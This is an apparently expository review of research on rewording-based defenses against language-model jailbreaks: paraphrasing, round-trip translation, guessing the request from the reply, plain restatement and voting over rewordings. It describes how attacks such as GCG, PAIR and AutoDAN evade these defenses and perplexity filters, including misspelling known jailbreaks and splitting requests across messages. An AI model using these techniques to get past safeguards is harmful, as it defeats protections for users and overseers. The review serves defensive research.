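After paraphrasing, attacks on Alpaca succeeded 88% of the time, 7 points below the rate for plain requests. Jain and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5 sometimes detected a harmful request and wrote an apology instead of a paraphrase. Alpaca then received the apology as its prompt. If the paraphraser has its own safety training, an attacker has to get past two models that might refuse.

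The scoring rule may understate this benefit. If GPT-3.5 apologizes and the protected model replies "No problem, how can I help?", the reply contains no refusal phrase and counts as a successful attack, even though the attacker has learned nothing.

A defender can't rely on these refusals, because they depend on the paraphraser detecting that something is wrong. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that a version of GPT-3.5 refused in less than 1% of cases when asked to paraphrase readable jailbreak prompts. Many such prompts describe a role or set up a story without stating a harmful request, which may be why the model rarely refused.

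A paraphraser that refuses harmful prompts may also refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous. If most of the protection comes from refusals, the defender could instead use a model to detect harmful prompts and leave the harmless ones unchanged.

### What paraphrasing costs ordinary users

Jain and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, to measure how paraphrasing affects the quality of a model's replies. A chat model compares each reply with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered performance by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco.

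Jain and colleagues suspect that part of the loss occurred because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Better instructions to the paraphraser might prevent some of these mistakes, as they did for Sultana and colleagues, who had trouble getting GPT-4o to paraphrase. The 100-token limit probably contributed too, since GPT-3.5 would have had to shorten a long instruction or stop partway through. Jain and colleagues expected greater losses on prompts that include worked examples, where small details of format can matter.

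*SafeDecoding* (2024) reports that paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, which includes writing, mathematics, coding and extracting information from text, from 6.70 to 5.76 out of 10. On 800 instructions from another test, Just-Eval, the average rating fell only from 4.34 to 4.19 out of 5. The loss may be larger on MT-Bench because a changed number or variable name can ruin a mathematics or coding question. The paper's own defense, which changes how the model chooses its next words and leaves the prompt alone, lowered the MT-Bench score only to 6.63.

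Jain and colleagues also tried a gentler way to disturb a suffix without changing its letters. They split tokens at random, so that "studying" might become the two tokens "study" and "ing", hoping to break the exact token sequence that GCG had found. This lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval score from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%.

But the suffixes still worked on 52% of requests to each model, so splitting tokens was a much weaker defense than paraphrasing. It also raised the rate at which Vicuna answered harmful requests without a suffix from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues speculate that training had taught the model to refuse requests split in the normal way, and that this refusal carried over poorly to unusual splits.

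### Paraphrasing only suspicious prompts

To spare most users this cost, Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a filter flags. GCG suffixes are easy to flag because they look nothing like ordinary writing. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the filter computes the average

−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. The average is high when the text is hard to predict, and its exponential is called perplexity. The filter flags any prompt whose average exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value for any AdvBench request without a suffix. They also built a windowed version that checks ten tokens at a time, so that a long, ordinary request can't hide a short stretch of gibberish.

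In tests with five models, the windowed filter caught every GCG prompt but also flagged about 9% of AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions. That share ranged from 2% to 16% depending on which model supplied the probabilities. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject one ordinary prompt in ten, but paraphrasing those prompts instead would do less harm. If paraphrasing reduced quality by 10% on a tenth of prompts, the average loss would be 1%.

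The true loss would probably be higher, because the flagged prompts are not typical. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. A paraphraser is also most likely to spoil prompts that contain them.

A better threshold can reduce false alarms. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a filter that measures how rare each pair of neighboring tokens is in a collection of a trillion tokens. They set it to pass 99.9% of ordinary text, and it still stopped nearly all GCG attacks that weren't designed to evade it. But the collection was mainly English. The filter flagged only one of 300 test requests in English, but it flagged 29% of the same requests in German, 69% in Finnish, and none in Chinese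 or Korean. A system that paraphrased flagged prompts would therefore give some users worse service because of the language they write in.

An attacker can also avoid the paraphraser by writing a prompt that the filter doesn't flag. Jain and colleagues tried this by having GCG search for suffixes that were both effective and easy to predict, but the two goals conflicted. When they weighted predictability as heavily as they could before the attack stopped working, only about 20% of the prompts passed the windowed filter.

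Boreiko and colleagues reached a different conclusion using a stronger attack based on random search. One of them, Jonas Geiping, had also worked on the 2023 experiments. They adapted the attack to the windowed filter and ran it on Llama 2, which has more safety training than Vicuna. The attack succeeded on 62% of requests, compared with 90% without the filter. They write that the earlier failure to beat the filter had created "a false sense of security". If the system paraphrased only flagged prompts, attacks that evaded the filter would reach the model unchanged.

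Paraphrasing could still make the filter more useful, because a defender who paraphrases flagged prompts instead of rejecting them can reasonably flag more. When Boreiko and colleagues set their token-pair filter to pass 95% of ordinary text instead of 99.9%, it became difficult to make the same attack succeed on more than 25% of requests to Llama 2. Paraphrasing one harmless prompt in twenty might be acceptable, though rejecting that many would be hard to justify.

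No perplexity threshold will catch attacks written in ordinary language. The Gemini researchers found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable strings but poorly against one that produced readable text.

A defender could instead use a model trained to recognize attacks to choose which prompts to paraphrase. Nasr and colleagues tested four such detectors against prompt injection. Their search had access to each detector's confidence score, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the other. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

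### Making the paraphraser write the suffix

An attacker with access to the paraphraser's parameters can search for an input that makes it write out a working suffix. Jain and colleagues tested this by running GCG on an open chat model used as the paraphraser, which they call Llama 2 in the main text and Vicuna in the appendix. The optimized input made the model return all ten tokens of the target string.

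This one example shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. The target was half as long as the suffixes in the main experiment, and the input was many times longer than the target. The input was also gibberish, so a perplexity filter would probably flag it. But in a system that paraphrases flagged prompts, flagging the input would send it to the paraphraser, as the attacker intends. The filter would help only if the system rejected the prompt or also checked the paraphrase.

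Jain and colleagues did not try this attack on GPT-3.5, whose parameters OpenAI keeps secret. An attacker could prepare an input on a paraphraser with public parameters and hope that it also works on one with secret parameters, but Jain and colleagues left open how hard this would be. Researchers studying a test case called the Purple Problem later found an easier way to get past a paraphraser.

### Whether a costly search protects the model

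Researchers usually test defenses for image classifiers against an attacker who knows all the parameters but can change the picture only slightly. Jain and colleagues argue that neither condition suits chat models. Nobody inspects prompts for small changes, so the attacker can add as much text as the model will accept. In practice, computation limits the attacker, so Jain and colleagues propose capping the number of times an attack may run the model. Their own attacks used 513,000 runs across two models.

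They also think it is too strict to test defenses against attackers who have full access to the parameters. Companies keep the parameters of models such as ChatGPT secret, and someone who obtains a model's parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing, so they don't need a suffix. They therefore recommend judging defenses mainly in gray-box conditions. They point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID also depend largely on secret parameters.

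On this view, a paraphraser is valuable if it greatly increases the computation needed to find a working suffix, even if an attacker with full access could eventually succeed. An attack on an image can work after a single gradient computation, so requiring ten times as much computation hardly matters. A suffix search already needs thousands of runs, and a tenfold increase could make it impractical for some attackers. Jain and colleagues cautioned that the advantage might not last. If researchers found much better ways to search over text, chat models would be about as hard to defend as image classifiers.

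One of their own examples shows the risk of relying on attacks being computationally demanding. They cited the image purifier DiffPure as a defense that nobody had broken, and noted that attacking it might just take too much computation. A better attack later sharply reduced its accuracy.

Boreiko and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to get past a filter. The median attack on Llama 2 took 3.42 × 10¹⁶ operations without a filter and 2.34 × 10¹⁷, about seven times as many, with Jain and colleagues' windowed filter. A data-center processor that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the filtered attack in about 40 minutes. That might discourage someone who is just curious, but it is a short wait for an attacker who wants one particular answer.

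The attack had the same 62% success rate against the token-pair filter, but needed only 1.5 times as much compute. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that the extra compute needed to beat the windowed filter doesn't make the model more robust, and only makes its weaknesses harder for researchers to find. Jain and colleagues could reply that real attackers also have limited budgets. Both points can be true, but an evaluation with a modest compute budget can't show whether a defense is strong or only makes successful attacks slower to find.

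Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defense isn't secure just because breaking it takes a modest amount of computing. They distinguish codes that no existing computer could break from defenses that a cluster of graphics processors could break in a day. Making gradients harder to compute also doesn't stop attackers who don't use them. On a selection of their test scenarios, an automated search without gradients succeeded 69% of the time, and human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time.

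Their results also give some idea of how much it helps to keep a defense secret. They attacked MELON, a defense against prompt injection that runs the model a second time with a different prompt and looks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. The search still succeeded 76% of the time with no explicit knowledge of the defense, compared with 95% with complete knowledge. The study's twelve defenses did not include paraphrasing, so this is only indirect evidence about it.

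Gradient-based searches have also improved. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed search algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods with the same amount of computation.

### Newer attacks on a paraphrased model

Two papers that first appeared in October 2025 tested new attacks against paraphrasing. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini as the paraphraser, and *NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4. In both papers, the protected model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024). Both also tested GCG and two other suffix attacks, COLD-Attack and AdvPrefix.

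| Attack | Xiu and colleagues, no defense | Xiu and colleagues, paraphrased | Huang and colleagues, no defense | Huang and colleagues, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 12% | 24% | 15% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 4% | 42% | 23% |
| AdvPrefix | 25% | 11% | 17% | 12% |
| The new attack | 100% | 98% | 97% | 61% |

Paraphrasing reduced the success of every older attack, as it had in 2023. But GCG succeeded on fewer than half the requests even without a defense, so a low rate after paraphrasing is less impressive here than it was on Vicuna. The new attacks, a harder test, succeeded on most requests despite the paraphraser.

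The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different judges and allowed the attacks different amounts of search. Huang and colleagues also told their paraphraser, GPT-4, not to refuse, which removed the second layer of protection that Jain and colleagues had noticed. Their 61% therefore measures the effect of rewording alone, and a paraphraser that could refuse might have stopped more.

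Xiu and colleagues ran their attack with the paraphraser in place, so the search could use the defended system's replies. They counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. The 98% is therefore the success rate of a persistent attacker. Jain and colleagues instead tested suffixes made without any knowledge of the paraphraser.

Xiu and colleagues attribute their result to the attack adding short, fluent phrases whose effect depends on their meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves.

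## Rewording against readable jailbreak prompts

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that paraphrasing was much less effective against readable jailbreak prompts than against garbled ones. They used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase inputs to the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and attacked it on 100 AdvBench requests, once with GCG and once with their own AutoDAN. Without a defense, each attack succeeded on 97% of the requests. Paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate to 6% but AutoDAN's only to 68%. When they examined the paraphrases, they found that GPT-3.5 usually discarded the GCG suffixes as garbled text, while AutoDAN's prompts kept their meaning.

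AutoDAN's success rate still fell by 29 points, so some of its effect depended on exact wording. Its search starts from a handwritten jailbreak that worked on only 34% of requests to Vicuna, and the search accounted for the rest of AutoDAN's success. A paraphraser can undo some of the search's wording changes while leaving the story intact.

The effect of paraphrasing on AutoDAN depends on the model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, repeated the test on 50 requests with larger models and with GPT-4 as the judge. On Vicuna, paraphrasing cut AutoDAN's success rate from 96% to 70%, close to the earlier result. On Llama 2, it cut the rate from 60% to zero. The handwritten prompt had worked on only 2% of requests when Liu and colleagues tried it on a smaller Llama 2, so nearly all of AutoDAN's success there came from the optimized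 wording. Paraphrasing disrupted that wording and left a story that Llama 2 would refuse anyway.

### Translating a jailbreak through three languages

A jailbreak can also work by avoiding the words that a model has learned to refuse. A customer might ask the bookshop's chatbot to "disclose the narrative's ultimate resolution" instead of asking how the book ends. Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024), in *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, argue that translating the prompt out of English and back reverses this. A language unrelated to English may have no close match for an unusual phrase, so the translator has to use a more general one. In their example, "driving while under the influence" came back as "drunk driving". GPT-4 wrote posts encouraging it when given the original prompt, but not when given the translated one.

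Researchers used Google Translate to translate each prompt through several languages and then back into English. To check their explanation, they took 50 prompts that PAIR had generated for each of four chat models. After translation, the prompts were 6% to 7% shorter and contained almost 20% fewer words from outside the Oxford 3000, a list of common English words.

On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 52% with one randomly chosen language and to about 31% with three. With three languages from outside the Indo-European family, which includes English and most European languages, it fell to 26%. Adding languages therefore helped more than choosing distant ones, which lowered the rate by about 5 points. Across all four models, the three-language version stopped about 70% of the attacks.

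It also stopped 10% to 30% more attacks than several kinds of rewording by GPT-4, including ordinary paraphrasing and replacing words with synonyms. GPT-4 sometimes returned the prompt unchanged, and Yung and colleagues checked its paraphrases by hand before recording the results. GPT-4 might do worse in an automatic system, which would have no such check.

Translation was less effective against GCG, stopping a little over 70% of attacks on Vicuna, while Jain and colleagues' paraphraser had stopped 74 of 79 (94%). The difference may arise because a chat model can drop text that makes no sense, whereas a translator is designed to translate everything.

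The word counts are consistent with the claim that translation makes a request plainer, but the shorter prompts may also have lost some of the instructions that made the jailbreak work. In that case, Vicuna might give a muddled or harmless answer without identifying the request as harmful. Yung and colleagues don't report how many of the failed attacks ended in refusals.

Yung and colleagues' test on harmless inputs suggests that translation loses a good deal of detail. GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 grade-school math problems as written and 357 after translation, so the number of wrong answers more than doubled, from 65 to 143. They call this impact low because GPT-4 kept more than 80% of its original performance, but it is a large loss for a step that every message goes through. Math problems are an unusually severe test, and translation would probably affect casual questions less. They tested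 no other kind of harmless input.

They also didn't test an adaptive attack. PAIR generated all its prompts against undefended models, so none of them had to work after translation. An attacker could run PAIR unchanged against the defended system. Wang and colleagues ran that test on a paraphraser while studying a different defense.

### Guessing the request from the reply

Wang and colleagues call their method backtranslation, but it involves no foreign language. It works backward from an answer to the question that might have produced it:

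1. The protected model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal.
2. A second language model reads only that answer and guesses what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to pick the most harmful request if several are possible.
3. The protected model answers the guessed request.
4. If the model refuses the guessed request, the user gets a standard refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer from step 1.

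The reworded request is only a test, so an honest user whose request passes gets an answer to the exact words they wrote. The attacker also has less direct control over the second model, because it works from an answer the attacker didn't write.

In one example, a PAIR prompt asked GPT-3.5 to play a criminal mastermind planning a heist. A paraphraser changed "steal" to "pilfer" but kept the role and the plan, and GPT-3.5 complied. Guessing the request from GPT-3.5's reply instead produced "Steal from a high-value target", without the mastermind or the story, and GPT-3.5 refused it.

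The table gives attack success rates on 50 requests. The persuasive prompts come from an attack called PAP, which Wang and colleagues evaluated with a stricter judge.

| Attack | Protected model | No defense | Paraphrasing | Guessed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Vicuna | 92% | 16% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 96% | 70% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 60% | 0% | 2% |
| PAIR, made without the defense | Vicuna | 92% | 20% | 6% |
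| PAIR, run against the defense | Vicuna | 92% | 96% | 44% |
| PAIR, made without the defense | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 22% | 12% |
| PAIR, run against the defense | GPT-3.5 | 64% | 36% | 24% |
| PAIR, made without the defense | Llama 2 | 36% | 10% | 2% |
| PAIR, run against the defense | Llama 2 | 36% | 46% | 6% |
| Persuasive prompts | GPT-3.5 | 92% | 62% | 30% |

Paraphrasing cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 92% to 20% when PAIR prepared its prompts without the defense. When PAIR ran against the paraphrased system, the rate was 96%, so the paraphraser gave no protection. The search was modest, with 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each. On Llama 2, PAIR succeeded more often with the paraphraser than without it, although the difference is only five requests and PAIR's search is random.

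These figures make Yung and colleagues' 26% hard to rely on. Translation might hold up better than GPT-3.5's paraphrasing, but the 26% came from the easy kind of test, on which paraphrasing had also looked good. Part of the drop in such tests may also be due to chance, because PAIR stops when a prompt works. If the model's replies vary, some of those prompts would fail on a second try even without a defense.

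Guessing the request from the reply did much better than paraphrasing against the adaptive PAIR attack, but 44% of attacks on Vicuna still succeeded. Like paraphrasing, the method can help only if the protected model refuses the plainly worded request, and Vicuna had little safety training. Wang and colleagues also expect the method to struggle against attacks that use ciphers, since the second model may not be able to read the reply. They did not run GCG or AutoDAN against the defended system, because both searches need probabilities that are hard to define for a system with several stages.

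The scoring favors the defenses somewhat. For all but the persuasive prompts, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 rated the reply 10 out of 10 for harmfulness, so a reply rated 9 counted as a successful defense. But the same rule applied to every defense, so it shouldn't change their ranking much.

The main cost to honest users comes from bad guesses. If the second model guesses a harmful request behind a harmless answer, the user gets a refusal. To limit this, the system checks how probable the original answer would be if the guess were right. With the guessed request written S′ and the first 150 tokens of the answer written O₁, …, O₁₅₀, it computes

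(1/150) Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁).

If this average is −2 or lower, the system ignores the guess and returns the original answer. On MT-Bench, Vicuna scored 6.80 out of 10 with no defense, 6.11 with the guessing method but no filter, and 6.34 with the filter. However, an attacker might exploit the filter by getting the model to reply in such a peculiar form that the answer looks improbable given any plain request. The system would then skip the check.

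Paraphrasing lowered Vicuna's score less than guessing did, to 6.69. Paraphrasing caused a much larger loss in the SafeDecoding experiments, so the size of the loss may depend a good deal on the setup. On GPT-3.5, paraphrasing lowered the score more than guessing did, from 8.71 with no defense to 8.43, compared with 8.60 for guessing.

Guessing also takes time, because the protected model has to answer twice. The average time per MT-Bench question rose from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to recognize a refusal, cut this to 50 seconds, compared with 45 for paraphrasing.

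### When rewording helps the attacker

Attackers reword prompts too, because models can start refusing known jailbreaks. During 2023, people shared hundreds of handwritten jailbreaks on forums, chat servers and websites. Researchers who collected these prompts found that the most effective ones got the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 to answer over 99% of forbidden questions. On the November version, the rate for the most effective prompts fell to 47.7%, and the average over all the main types of prompt fell to 10.3%. Many of the old prompts triggered a refusal even when followed by the question "what is the result of 1 + 1". The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that detected jailbreak prompts.

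They then reworded the prompts and retested them on the November version. Translating the most effective prompts into Chinese and back raised their success rate from 47.7% to 60.0%. Having an earlier GPT-3.5 paraphrase them raised it to 68.7% or 71.4%, depending on the instruction. Misspelling 10% of the words raised it the most, to 85.7%. Typos don't make a request more persuasive, so this result suggests that the safeguard relied heavily on the prompts' familiar wording.

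These figures probably overstate the effect of a single rewording. The most effective prompts took 1.6 to 3.3 rewording attempts on average to beat the original success rate. An attacker can keep trying until a version works, but a defender's paraphraser usually rewords each prompt once.

Even so, a paraphraser in front of the November GPT-3.5 could have helped the attacker. A round trip through Chinese, a non-Indo-European language, is a shorter version of the defense that Yung and colleagues recommend, but here it made jailbreaks more successful. The PAIR prompts in their experiment were newly written for each model, so they had no familiar wording for translation to hide. A developer who uses both a paraphraser and a filter for known jailbreaks should therefore run the filter on the original text.

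Wang and colleagues tested ten fixed jailbreaks from public collections on Vicuna and found another case in which a defender's paraphraser backfired. Against one jailbreak, known as "John", paraphrasing did worse than no defense. They don't explain why, but the paraphraser may have made a clumsy prompt clearer. A different defense, which guesses the request from the model's reply, stopped more than 90% of attacks with each of the ten jailbreaks.

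Rewording can also weaken a jailbreak while disguising it. The defense in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares each prompt with known jailbreaks and sends it through further checks. The researchers had GPT-4o mini swap synonyms in 1,440 jailbreaks for up to 20 rounds, looking for versions that the comparison would miss. It missed 232, but later checks caught most of them, and only 20 prompts (1.4%) ended in a successful jailbreak, compared with 4.9% of the original prompts. The researchers suggest that the swaps removed cues on which the jailbreaks depended. They didn't check during the search whether each version still worked, and an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

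### Restating the request plainly

An ordinary paraphrase can make a jailbreak prompt easier or harder for the protected model to refuse, so it can lower or raise the jailbreak's success rate. Changing "driving while under the influence" to "drunk driving" makes a request plainer and easier to refuse, but changing "steal" to "pilfer" does the opposite. This may also explain why translation beat GPT-4's paraphrases in Yung and colleagues' test, since a paraphraser looking for a different word may choose a rarer one.

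A defender can do better by telling the rewriter to state the request plainly instead of preserving how the user put it. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Making Them a Malicious Database*, compared the two approaches. Their attack, QueryAttack, writes a harmful request in the style of computer code, such as a database query. The code is meaningful to the model but looks unlike the ordinary sentences used in most safety training. As a defense, they had the protected model first identify the parts of the query, then describe the request in ordinary language, and only then respond to that description. They tested this and the paraphrase defense on 50 requests:

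| Protected model | No defense | Paraphrasing | Plain restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 94% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 72% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 68% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 88% | 90% | 34% |

Paraphrasing raised the success rate on Llama by 2 points, but that is a difference of one request and could easily be chance. More importantly, most attacks survived paraphrasing on all four models, while plain restatement cut the success rate by more than half on three of them. On the fourth, GPT-3.5, paraphrasing did slightly better than restatement. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Zou and colleagues designed the restatement for this one attack and its instructions refer to the parts of such a query, whereas an attacker could switch to a different disguise.

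*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) describes a more general version. A language model rewrites each prompt five times, keeping the user's aim but removing any role-play, fictional setting or stated motive that isn't essential to it. Four small models then score the original and the rewrites for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages their scores for each version. It blocks the prompt if any version averages 6 or more, and passes the original unchanged if every version averages below 3. In between, if the rewrites score higher on average than the original, the protected model receives the riskiest rewrite with a warning, because that is the version it is most likely to refuse if the request is harmful. Otherwise it receives the original with a warning.

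The researchers tested the system with and without its rewriting step on three kinds of readable or encoded jailbreak. Rewriting lowered the average attack success rate from 49.3% to 8.6% on a version of Llama 3 without safety training, and from 35.5% to zero on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model that does refuse harmful requests. The same scoring models therefore missed many jailbreaks in their original form that they detected in plain language. However, none of the attacks were adapted to the defense, and an attacker could look for a story that the rewriter keeps as essential.

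Translation can similarly help a filter when an attack uses a language as a disguise. *Obscure but Effective* (2026) tests attack prompts written in classical Chinese. Adding translation before the output filter cut their success rate on DeepSeek-Reasoner from 36% to 26%.

Removing context can hurt honest users, because a story or a stated purpose is sometimes the whole point of a request. If a novelist wants a scene and asks how a character might pick a lock, a rewriter that removes the fictional context leaves only a question about picking locks. On harmless questions chosen to sound dangerous, SRD-GUARD refused 8% with the Llama model and 12% with DeepSeek, about 2 percentage points more than the models did without it. An older method, which has the model analyze the intention behind a prompt before answering, refused 46% and 38%. SRD-GUARD takes a lot of computation, though, because every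 prompt requires five rewrites and 24 risk scores.

Other designs use a plain restatement with fewer steps. *SAID* (2025) has the protected model summarize the user's goal in one sentence, ignoring background stories and indirect phrasing, and then checks whether the model would refuse that goal. This resembles Wang and colleagues' guessing method, but it summarizes the prompt, which the attacker controls, instead of the reply. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) trains a separate guard model to look for hidden harmful aims. The guard may then refuse the prompt or rewrite it into a harmless one, which deliberately changes what the user asked for.

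How much paraphrasing adds depends on what the protected model already refuses. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 readable jailbreaks from public sources on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without any defense, four of the models refused every jailbreak, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. With a defense that votes over faithful rewordings, the average success rate rose slightly, from 13.3% to 16.0%. Because the jailbreaks were public, developers may have trained some of the models to refuse them, and new ones could succeed more often.

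Pratap and colleagues also spread a harmful request over four messages, and the four models that had refused everything were still vulnerable. These attacks succeeded 42% of the time on average across the six models, even with a monitor checking the conversation. Each message could look harmless by itself, so a rewriter given only one message at a time would have no harmful aim to restate.

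## Voting over paraphrased and summarized prompts

The voting defense that Pratap and colleagues tried on public jailbreaks is called SemanticSmooth. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. A chatbot's replies rarely match word for word, so a system can't simply return the most common one. SemanticSmooth therefore votes only on whether to refuse:

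1. Make ten reworded copies of the prompt.
2. Have the protected model answer each copy separately.
3. Have a judge, GPT-3.5, decide whether each reply refuses or complies.
4. Take the majority verdict.
5. Choose at random one of the replies that agree with the majority, and send it to the user.

Suppose a customer hides a request for a novel's ending inside a story, and the bookshop's chatbot refuses seven of the ten copies of the prompt. The customer then receives one of the seven refusals. If the chatbot had refused only three copies, the customer would receive one of the seven replies that give the ending away.

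The procedure comes from *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), an earlier defense that changes random characters in each copy of the prompt instead of paraphrasing it. It can insert characters, replace characters scattered through the prompt, or overwrite one continuous stretch. GCG suffixes often stop working after a few changes. With scattered replacements and more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to below 1%. Robey and colleagues also adapted GCG to attack a simplified stand-in for the defense, but the resulting suffixes worked no better against SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG suffixes.

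PAIR's prompts survived more often. SmoothLLM only halved their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, probably because a story with a few wrong letters is still readable. The wrong letters also make harmless prompts harder to follow. When Robey and colleagues changed many characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some automated judges counted that reply as a successful jailbreak. Robey and colleagues suggested paraphrasing the copies instead, as SemanticSmooth does. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic version.

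### Seven rewordings and a policy for choosing among them

SemanticSmooth can reword a prompt in seven ways:

- correct its spelling and grammar
- put its verbs in the past tense
- replace nouns and verbs with similar words
- translate it into French and ask for the answer in English
- paraphrase it
- summarize it
- reformat it under headings such as "Task" and "Requirement"

The protected model rewords the prompt itself. Correcting spelling or changing tense leaves most prompts nearly intact, while summarizing or reformatting can change them a good deal. A defender wants to change attacks heavily and harmless prompts lightly, so Ji and colleagues trained a small neural network, which they call a policy, to choose among the rewordings. For each prompt, the policy assigns a probability to each of the seven rewordings, and the system uses these probabilities to pick one at random for each of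 the ten copies.

Let x′ be a jailbreak prompt, x an honest one, and T a rewording drawn from the policy. Training maximizes

E[−JUDGE(f(T(x′)))] + E[CORRECT(f(T(x)))].

JUDGE is 1 if the protected model f complies and −1 if it refuses, so the policy gains a point when f refuses a jailbreak and loses one when f answers it. CORRECT is 1 for a correct answer to an honest prompt and −1 for a wrong one. The reward depends on a single rewording instead of a vote of ten, which reduces the compute needed for training. Ji and colleagues trained the policy on 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 ordinary instructions, none of which appeared in their tests.

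The trained policy mostly summarizes or reformats jailbreaks, while for ordinary instructions it mostly corrects the spelling or changes the tense. In effect, it has learned to detect attacks, but it rewords suspicious prompts more heavily instead of blocking them. This resembles Jain and colleagues' suggestion to paraphrase only the prompts that a filter flags.

### Transfer attacks

Ji and colleagues prepared jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests against undefended models, then tried them on the defended ones. The table gives the jailbreaks' success rates on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. The fifth column is the share of 541 instructions, such as to write only in lowercase letters, that the model followed correctly. The last column is the share of AlpacaEval comparisons it won.

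| Defense | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Instructions followed | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| Single paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacements | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Vote, spelling corrected | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% | 81.9% |
| Vote, paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
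| Vote, summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Vote, random mix of all seven | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Vote, learned policy | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

The learned policy stopped more attacks than a single paraphrase and reduced performance on benign prompts much less. It also worked well on data it was not trained on. AutoDAN succeeded only slightly more often than PAIR, and the AlpacaEval score fell by just 2.5 points.

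Voting seems to have contributed little against readable jailbreaks, and changing the kind of rewording helped more. PAIR and AutoDAN succeeded slightly more often against a vote over ten paraphrases than against a single paraphrase by GPT-3.5. The comparison isn't exact, because Vicuna wrote the ten paraphrases and may paraphrase worse than GPT-3.5. But if most faithful paraphrases preserve a jailbreak, it will survive a majority vote too.

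Correcting the spelling reduced PAIR's success rate from 100% to 52%, even though PAIR prompts rarely contain mistakes and the spell-checked copies are almost identical to the originals. Many of these jailbreaks probably work only some of the time, with or without a defense. The learned policy's reduction to 20% is therefore less impressive when compared with the 52% for spell-checking than with the 100% for no defense.

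The benefit to honest users also depends on the model. With the policy, GPT-3.5 followed 58.7% of the instructions, down from 60.8%, while Llama 2 followed 31.1%, down from 44.7%. Llama 2 followed 29.2% with a single paraphrase, so the policy had almost no advantage over that for Llama 2 on this test. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies heavily on the protected model, which has to write the rewordings as well as answer them.

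### Why summaries stop more attacks

A summary is more likely than a paraphrase to lose something a jailbreak needs, because it has to leave something out, while a paraphrase is supposed to keep everything in the prompt. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a PAIR prompt asks a character in a story to explain mail fraud and adds that crime is legal in the story's world. The paraphrase kept the imaginary world, while the summary dropped the point about legality. The summary still kept the fictional character and an instruction to begin the reply by agreeing, so summarizing doesn't necessarily reduce a jailbreak to the plain request.

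The same omissions cause trouble for honest users. Another example asked for a film review in English and entirely in lowercase. The paraphrase kept both requirements, but the summary dropped the one about English. Instructions with several precise requirements are affected most. Vicuna followed 29.1% of them with summaries and 40.7% with paraphrases.

Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *AutoJailbreak*, tested summarizing prompts as a defense on eight models, using one summary per prompt and no vote. They sorted the replies into successful jailbreaks, refusals, and replies that were harmless but off topic. Their own genetic attack succeeded on 92% of requests to GPT-3.5 without a defense and on 7% with summaries. However, GPT-3.5 refused only 24% of the summarized prompts and gave off-topic replies to 69%. On Qwen, summaries cut the attack's success from 99% to 7%, and 83% of the replies were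 off topic.

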